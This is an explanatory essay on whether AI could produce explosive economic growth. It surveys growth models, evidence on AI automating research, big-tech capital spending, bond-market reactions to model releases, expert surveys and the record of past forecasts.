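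Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and produces 33 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If machines took over all work at that ratio, output would grow by 3.3% a year. If TFP kept growing by 1.2% a year, each dollar of capital would produce more over time, and output growth would rise to 10% after about 49 years and 30% after about 120.

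Full automation therefore doesn't bring explosive growth soon unless the machines are also cheap. Suppose a digital worker costs $50,000 to build, loses a fifth of its value each year and produces $100,000 a year. At the same 25% investment rate, the economy grows by 0.25 × 2 − 0.20 = 30% a year. If the digital worker costs $100,000, growth is 5%. At $200,000, investment is too low to replace the machines that wear out.

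In *Explosive Growth from AI*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect digital workers to be cheap. They assume that computing costs no more than it does today and that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain. The number of effective workers could then grow by double-digit percentages every year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge substantial uncertainty about how much computation it would take to replace a human worker.

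### Machines that find ideas

Research could shorten the wait by raising TFP faster. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that new ideas have sped up growth before. For most of history, a better farming method fed more people, and more people came up with more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. After about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so new ideas no longer produced many more researchers. Growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person a year.

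The evidence for this account is suggestive but weak. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that the ones with the most people in 10,000 BCE had the most advanced technology in 1500. But data on ancient output are very uncertain, and other economists attribute the acceleration to a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution. The simplest curve that fits the data reaches infinite world output by 2047, so it is no basis for a forecast.

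Computers did not restart the loop because, although they gave researchers faster calculations, people still chose the questions and interpreted the answers. The number of researchers therefore still depended on the number of people. In his October 2025 slides for the Hoover Institution, Charles Jones notes that automation has been going on for decades and that continuing it may not raise growth. Growth would rise if AI made automation faster, and he writes that it could explode if machines did all the research.

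His equation for that extreme case, also a central concern of Aghion, Jones and Jones in their chapter on AI and growth, is

new ideas each year = K × A^φ

where A is now the stock of ideas and φ measures how old ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes discovery easier. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easy ideas. When production still needs people, capital grows roughly in step with ideas, so the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^φ. It therefore keeps rising if φ is above zero and falls if φ is below zero.

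With φ at 0.3, each doubling of the stock of ideas makes it grow 23% faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings takes about 5.3 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes 5 years, the stock becomes infinite after 27 years. If the first takes 35 years, which is growth of 2% a year, the stock becomes infinite after about 187 years. A model can therefore be mathematically explosive and still produce ordinary growth for generations.

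The evidence points to a negative φ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 1% more research eventually yields about a third of a percent more ideas, which corresponds to a φ of roughly −2. In this simple model, AI that did all research but no other work would not cause explosive growth, because ideas would get harder to find faster than extra machines could compensate.

The result would change if AI did everything else as well, because capital could then grow much faster than ideas. The fully automated economy above starts with growth of 3.3%. If machines also do the research, and ideas grow a third as fast as capital, growth reaches 10% after about 31 years instead of 49, and 30% after about 46 years instead of 120. After 55 years it is infinite. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the model must leave out something that would eventually slow growth, such as energy, land or the time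 it takes to build factories.

### Models of partial automation

The calculations above assume that AI can do everything. Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) simulates the economy before that point. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective computing power, which accounts for both hardware and better algorithms. This lets AI do more tasks and lets firms run more copies of AI on each task. The extra output pays for more investment.

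In the default simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and it reaches 30% once AI has automated between 50% and 70%. Epoch AI was surprised that growth rose so much so early.

There is historical reason to doubt those thresholds, since by Jones and Tonetti's measure, US firms automated about a third of the remaining human work between 2000 and 2023, yet growth stayed low. GATE's results differ mainly because its digital workers are so easy to multiply. It also has a single planner who chooses investment for the whole economy and, in the basic version, foresees the future perfectly. Real investors don't know whether AI will be able to do a job five years from now, and an optional setting lets users reduce investment to reflect that. The model includes adjustment costs, but its fixed list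 of tasks and simple treatment of consumer demand leave out some obstacles to growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into several sectors. Advances in one sector can help another, as better chips help software researchers, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

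In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, the same economists give lower thresholds than Epoch AI. They calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth and automating 13% would make it explosive. But the calculation assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, so the work left to people can never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. Their main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth explodes only when machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing.

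Which part of AI development speeds up also matters. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the chance that each of three loops could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for AI that improves its own software, 65% for AI that also designs better chips and 80% for AI that expands chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories, but it is the least likely to sustain itself.

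### What the forecasts mean in dollars

Leaders and researchers at AI companies expect some of this within about a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year (Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth in the coming decade could reach 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

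At such rates, annual output would rise $100 trillion above the baseline in less than 60 to 80 years. The table shows how long this would take at each rate, using the same starting points as before: $128 trillion and 2.5% baseline growth for the world, and $32.64 trillion and 2% for the United States.

| Growth with AI | Who expects it | Whole world grows this fast | Only the United States does |
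|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Moll and Imas's illustration | 20 years | 37 years |
| 10% | Amodei, lower figure | 7 years | 16 years |
| 15% | Amodei, upper figure | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 2.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 100% | Douglas | under 1 year | 2 years |

Compared with today's output instead of the baseline, world output is $100 trillion higher after about six years of 10% growth, or a little over two years of 30% growth. All these times start when growth reaches the stated rate, so a slow acceleration would add to them.

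Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post, but his guess for 2027 is much lower. He expects AI to roughly double US growth from 2% to 4%, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu supported the case for explosive growth by noting that growth accelerated after both the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolutions, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. But catching up is easier because poorer countries can copy existing technology, and 30% growth would be extraordinary even for them. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a century of growth at 3.5% would require profound changes in how the world uses resources, because output would be about 30 times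 as large. At 30% growth, the world would have to make the same changes in 13 years.

Some of the people who disagree have bet money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise must be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. They put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. They may need to think the chance is higher than that, since money would be worth less to them in a much richer economy. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a similar bet with a later deadline, in which Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would grow by 30% in a single year before 2043.

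### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and his fellow economist Alex Imas think the predicted explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they agree that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Even 4.5% would be remarkable. If the whole world grew at that rate, it would meet the most demanding version of the $100 trillion target in about 20 years.

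They recommend first considering how rich people will be, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in 15 years grows by 16.6% a year. At the second rate, it becomes a hundred times as large in 30 years. They argue that growth can reach double digits soon only if five assumptions all hold.

**Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy.** After ten years of 10% growth, output would be about 113% higher than after ten years of 2% growth. Under the weak-link formula, even infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by only 78% to 125%, assuming every displaced worker moves to another task. Extra investment would add to this, but automating cognitive work alone would barely support one decade of 10% growth. The best counterargument is that robots will soon do physical work too,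 as Bayesian Investor expects. But US workers currently use AI for only about 5% of their hours.

**People must keep spending heavily on what AI produces.** If half of all spending goes to automated goods whose output grows by 30% a year, and output of everything else grows by 1%, the economy grows by 15.5%. If the automated share falls to 10% as those goods get cheaper, growth drops to 3.9%. Imas expects such a shift. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that people will spend more on a "relational sector" of goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them. He explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human involvement would keep its value when machines are plentiful because humans are naturally scarce.

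Demand is more likely to level off for food or household goods than for investment. A family can have enough refrigerators, but a firm that earns a good return on power plants or chip factories has reason to build more. If investment became a much larger part of the economy, spending on automated production could stay high for a long time. Computing is not an example of this, because IT's share of US value added has hardly changed since 1985.

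**Somebody must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it.** Many growth models assume this by turning all savings into investment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the present boom has raised demand. Data-centre construction, set to be one of the largest peacetime investment expansions in US history, has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%. The economy was already close to full employment, so higher interest rates offset some of the extra demand.

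Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, and he warns that this is only one model. His estimate covers only the United States, whereas imported chips count as output in the countries that make them. The reply to this assumption is therefore fairly good for the world as a whole. If AI raised productive capacity quickly, central banks could let demand grow faster without causing inflation. It is less clear who would buy consumer goods if workers' share of income fell sharply, since investors tend to save more of their income than workers do.

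**AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value.** A single incident that destroyed 5% of output would set back an economy growing at 10% a year by only about six months. To hold growth down, the damage would have to increase every year. But incidents could also lead firms and governments to restrict AI, which would slow automation for much longer than the repairs take.

**AI must automate research and so make technology advance explosively.** The fastest forecasts depend most on this assumption, and it has the most recent evidence.

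### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI has become very good at some parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate program did the coding so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the scores. Compared with the best human expert on each problem, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost about a thirtieth as much per run and reached the same results with 2.3 times less computing time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

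A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models guessed that their research would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. If that relationship holds for smaller changes, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently would make research about 1.8 times as fast. The same guess suggests that adding AI researchers without adding chips would speed up research by much less than the increase in researchers.

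The 1.8 is probably too high for now. *TasteVal* gave each model a problem and a fixed budget, while real research also involves choosing the problem. The models were reaching good results sooner, but their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration.

Models still do worse at deciding what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which they had clear preferences. Human researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with researchers' published papers in four areas of computer science. The models often found the directions researchers were pursuing, but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

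Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also score badly. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that models aren't yet good at choosing problems. If people must still do this, it is a weak link in research, just as other human tasks are in production.

Reports from AI companies differ on the overall effect. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google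 DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help, just as US growth might have slowed without computers. *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* lists four possible results of automating AI research: a singularity, a steeper trend, a one-time boost, or a continuation of the present trend. The DeepMind report best fits a continuation. *TasteVal*'s three-month doubling trend would fit a steeper trend, but it covers less than a year.

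Faster AI research would also have to speed up research in other sectors. In Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, that takes only 5% automation in those sectors, but a new drug or battery still needs physical tests. Korinek and colleagues kept research's share of GDP fixed and found almost no effect on ideas by 2030. The results differ mostly because the models allow different feedback, and current data are not enough to show which is more realistic.

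### Signs of an approaching explosion

Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If machines were becoming good substitutes for people, capital should earn a rising share of income, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity growth should accelerate. The US economy passed only two of his seven tests, and the trends behind those two were so slow that a singularity would be about a century away.

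More recent figures also show little sign of an acceleration. Machines' share of income is larger than it was in 1950, but computers' share has fallen since the late 1990s, and TFP growth has picked up only slightly since 2023. Firms still use AI lightly, so these figures can't rule out a later acceleration. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where US growth reaches 15%, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and a change that large in four years would be easy to see in the data.

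## What investors and surveyed experts expect

Economists can also base growth forecasts on what people already do with their money, rather than on tasks or research. A company that builds a data centre must expect customers to pay for it. Someone who lends to the government for thirty years accepts an interest rate that depends partly on how rich people expect to be by then. Economists can work out how much growth would justify such decisions. The simpler method is to ask people what they expect, as a large survey did last winter.

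### What the spending on data centres implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Jessica Wachter teaches finance at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Equivalent share of US GDP |
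|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2025 figure is lower than the $412 billion in TechInformed's count, probably because the table uses Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years, which end in June and May. The Wachters estimated the 2027 figure from contracts and leases that the firms have disclosed. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that after the third quarter the four largest spenders expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, compared with $690 billion in the Wachters' table. They spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

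The argument relies on the rule behind growth accounting, that a firm adds equipment until the last dollar's worth only covers its cost. If AI did not become more productive, a firm that tripled its equipment would earn less from each machine and lose money. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning is therefore proportional to productivity.

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the five firms owned $620 billion of equipment. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor *m*. Between 2024 and 2027, the firms have to replace one year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock to *m* times its size, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

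total spending = $620 billion × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*]

The spending in the table totals $2,452 billion over those four years, which makes *m* about 2.7. If AI's productivity rose by less than that, the investment would lose money.

Before the jump, the model's AI sector produced about 3.1% of US output. If its output becomes 2.7 times as large and the rest of the economy stays the same, GDP rises by 3.1% × 1.7, or a little over 5%. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another breakthrough, with a jump of the same size, in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

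| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Chance | AI sector's share of US output | Extra US GDP | Same dollars as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | about 1% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | about 4% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | about 13% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, matters for the $100 trillion because the five firms invest and sell all over the world, while the model compares them with the US economy alone. An extra $1.5 trillion a year is 5% of US output but only about 1% of world output. Even the singularity scenario falls slightly short of the 14% needed for a yearly gain of $100 trillion by 2096, unless firms elsewhere or AI's users also gain substantially.

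For the years after 2030, the Wachters infer the chance of further jumps from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were about 1% of share prices. Investors who want a return of roughly 8% a year after inflation must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth on average. The 7% is probably too high, because the 1% leaves out the cash companies return by buying back their own shares.

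In the simulations, AI adds an average of 30% to US output by 2050 on the moderate path and 231% on the singularity path, but outcomes vary widely. In 44% of the simulated futures, no further jump comes between 2030 and 2050, and the gain on the moderate path stays at about 5%.

Wachter and Wachter also estimate that the AI sector's average output will pass $30 trillion a year in about 2040 in the singularity scenario, 2055 in the transformative one and 2071 in the moderate one. If it keeps growing at the model's 6.8% a year, it will pass $100 trillion about 18 years later, in roughly 2058, 2073 and 2089. But a few futures with many jumps pull up these averages. On a typical path, the sector grows by about 4% a year, and the dates are around 2075, 2100 and 2125.

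### Are the firms overinvesting?

The calculation reflects what managers believe, and they may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to multiply for years. Their investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, but demand did not justify the capacity, and WorldCom, one of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. An economist who applied this method to telecoms in 2000 would have concluded that productivity had jumped. AI investment was just below the telecoms peak in 2025 and is set to be well above it this year.

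Although the builders lost money, other companies could use the cables later. Overbuilt AI capacity would be worth less to the economy because servers wear out or become obsolete in about four years. Many would be scrap by the time demand caught up, though the buildings and power connections would last much longer.

Competition can also cause overinvestment even when nobody is wrong about the technology. If each firm expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market needs. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it would be the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This doesn't rule out overinvestment, because a firm that expects to take its rivals' customers will invest as if its own productivity had jumped, even if the industry gains nothing.

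The Wachters see railways as the closest historical parallel. US track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railways abandoned about 63% of it, but only decades later, when cars and highways had taken their traffic. US output per person rose 2.8-fold over the railway era, which they treat as evidence that the productivity gain was real. But a 2.8-fold rise in 60 years is 1.7% a year, slightly less than the long-run trend. Railways may have raised output a great deal, but this growth rate does not prove it.

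The moderate result holds up fairly well even if much of the spending is wasted. If a quarter of the spending from 2024 to 2027 turned out to be a mistake, the formula would give a 2.1-fold jump and a gain in US output of about 3.5%. If half of it did, the jump would be 1.6-fold and the gain 1.7%, nearly the same as in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario and still larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

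A different weakness of the larger scenarios is that the model adds AI output to all other output as if the two were the same good, so the AI sector can grow without its prices falling. In computing, falling prices offset growing use, and its share of the economy hardly changed. This objection matters less for the first jump, because present spending makes sense only if the firms' revenue rises. For later jumps, AI would have to overcome the weak links that kept computing's share small. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that it might not, and represent this through the chance that no more jumps arrive.

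Recent results from the firms are mixed. Seven large technology companies increased their combined revenue by 20.5% in the year to the third quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The four biggest investors increased capital spending at about four times that rate. Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48%, so demand for computing is strong. But Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow can cover. Five of them issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

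Shareholders have started to distinguish between companies that spend heavily on AI. In July, Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in a day after reporting its fastest cloud growth in four years, while Meta's shares fell by nearly 8% and Alphabet's by about 7% after the two companies raised their spending plans, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Investors worried that neither company's spending had a clear payoff.

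### What interest rates imply

Interest rates on government bonds offer a check that does not depend on the AI companies' judgement. If people expect to be much richer in thirty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. In the simplest version,

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth in consumption per person

where *γ* measures how much people dislike having their spending vary over time. With *γ* at 2, a common choice, one extra point of expected growth raises the rate by two points. Fear that AI could kill everyone would also raise rates, since saving for a future one may not see is pointless.

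The yield on 30-year US bonds that protect against inflation was about 2.7% in May. With *γ* at 1 and no impatience, that would imply growth of 2.7% a year, and more realistic values imply less. Bond investors clearly aren't counting on growth of 10% or 30%, but they could still think it possible. In the Wachters' model, growth eventually averages about 7% a year, but with moderately cautious investors the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Nobody in the model knows whether the next jump will come, so people value a safe payment for the years when it doesn't.

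How yields change when AI news arrives may be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. In the July 2026 version of the paper, long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula predicts that good news about growth would raise yields instead.

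Andrews and Farboodi ruled out several other explanations by comparing the releases with randomly chosen dates, leaving out up to three releases at a time, and controlling for economic news. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around releases that moved the date earlier, which suggests that bond investors were reacting to progress in AI.

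In their simplest model, the average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Neither is a natural response to an impressive new AI model. One alternative explanation is that investors expect the gains to go mainly to shareholders, leaving the people who buy safe bonds no better off. Another is that wealthy shareholders will save much of their gains and put some into bonds.

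*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, offers an explanation based on the government's budget. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, but spending on pensions and health care rises much less. The government's debt becomes safer, so investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points.

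Around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.066 percentage points within three days. By one estimate, that would correspond to about a hundredth of a percentage point of extra annual growth per release. This account fits the fall in yields better than the simple formula does, but it assumes that Congress will not spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did after the boom of the late 1990s.

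The pattern may be less reliable than it looks. Dan Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeats an earlier version of the Andrews and Farboodi study and adds open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median open release. With open and closed models combined, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero. The earlier estimates also implied that model releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. That would be an extraordinarily large effect for product launches, so other news may explain part of it.

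Bond prices therefore do not support a confident forecast of explosive growth. They are consistent with a wide range of smaller gains, including none.

### What surveyed experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on the question, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The researchers paid the participants, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

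The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, about 2.5%. They also invited leading economists such as Nobel laureates, but only two of that group remain in the sample. To correct some of the imbalance, they gave more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience. This changed the results little, but it can't correct for any difference in views between economists who were willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and those who weren't.

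Participants forecast US growth twice, first overall and then under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the "rapid" one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work and compresses years of research into months or days. An ability counted only if AI matched people's cost and reliability. Economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

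| Median forecast of US growth, % a year | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The economists' 2.5% is above most official and private forecasts, which average about 2.0% for the next few years and 1.7% for the long run. If AI accounted for all of that difference, its contribution would be well above the 0.19 points needed for the yearly $100 trillion, provided the whole world gained as much as the United States. But 2.5% is also close to the 2.4% average of 2021 to 2025, so some participants may have expected recent growth to continue.

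The economists expect TFP growth to rise from about 1.0% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. The researchers compare this with the computer boom of the late 1990s, which raised TFP growth by about 0.65 points. The economists expect about half of that acceleration by 2030 and roughly all of it by 2050, so their typical forecast is something like a slower computer boom.

In the rapid scenario, the US economy reaches $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion in the economists' overall forecast. These figures appear to be in 2017 prices. Applying the same growth to 2025 output of $30.8 trillion gives about $71 trillion and $57 trillion, a difference of $14 trillion a year. This difference understates AI's full contribution because the overall forecast already includes some effect from AI.

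Even so, 3.5% is a modest figure for a world in which machines outperform people at most work. In their written explanations, participants mentioned the decades that electricity and PCs took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some economists also expected many people to stop working. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs.

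The economists are much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than about their overall forecast. Their typical 80% range for growth in 2045–49 runs from 1% to 7%, and even the top is below the 10% to 15% that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested.

### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham argued that economists disagree about AI's impact mainly because they expect different capabilities. Karger and colleagues could test this because each participant estimated both the probability of each scenario and the growth it would bring.

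Karger and colleagues split disagreement about long-run outcomes into disagreement about AI's capabilities and disagreement about its economic effects, and found that most of it was about economic effects. For example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2% with slow AI and 4% with rapid AI, but one thinks rapid AI has a 10% chance and the other 60%. They forecast average growth of 2.2% and 3.2%, and they disagree only about capabilities. If both instead put the chance at 30%, but one expects 3% growth with rapid AI and the other 7%, their forecasts are 2.3% and 3.5%, and they disagree only about economic effects. Differences within each surveyed group were also larger than those between groups, so economists disagree with one another more than with AI experts.

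The result probably exaggerates the role of economics somewhat. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the growth forecasts run to 2050. Two people who accept the same rapid scenario may still expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economic effects. The scenario descriptions are also short, so people may imagine different machines. Still, the finding fits the dispute between Jones and Tonetti and their critics. Both sides agree that AI is improving quickly but differ on how much weak links will limit what it adds.

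### How earlier forecasts turned out

The early 1990s are a good test of official forecasts, because a computer-driven boom was about to start. In *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1993), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for the US Congress, expected growth to be too slow to reduce the federal deficit. They projected a deficit of $357 billion in 1998, when the government in fact ran a surplus, and one of about $650 billion in 2003.

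That projection was wrong partly because Congress raised taxes and cut spending in August 1993. By September, CBO (1993) had lowered its projection to an average deficit of $200 billion for 1995 to 1998. Faster growth and a rising stock market, which increased tax receipts, account for much of the remaining error.

The September report included a box on whether productivity growth had a new trend, but the forecasters' method made a break hard to foresee. CBO testified in early 1994 that its projections beyond two years relied on trends in the labour force, productivity and saving. A year later, it expected a moderate slowdown at the end of 1995 and during 1996, and hardly changed its projections for 1997 to 1999. Productivity growth instead roughly doubled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 1992 to 2001 was the last ten-year period in which the US economy grew by more than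 3.5% a year.

Today's economists' forecast of 2.5% could be wrong in the same way, because it stays close to recent growth. But forecasters have also missed slowdowns, as Oliner and colleagues did in 2007, so the 1990s are a better guide to the size of likely errors than to their direction.

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics,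 such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI had solved 94% by September. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of this year may be too high, though he expects the result to fall within his range. He chose which forecasts to compare, and he has long argued that powerful AI may arrive soon, so his selection may favour that view.

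Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with results more systematically for a single year and found smaller errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two tests of programming and computer use were fairly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Forecasters seem to do reasonably well over a year but fall behind over longer periods when progress speeds up.

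Forecasts of AI's economic effects have so far been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. The same people could therefore greatly underestimate what AI can do and still be about right about its effect on the economy.

If economists have underestimated progress in AI, the 14% chance they give the rapid scenario is probably too low. But raising it to 50% would lift their growth forecast for 2050 only from 2.5% to about 2.9%, and raising it to 100% would lift the forecast only to 3.5%. To forecast 10% growth, they would have to change their minds about how highly capable AI affects an economy.
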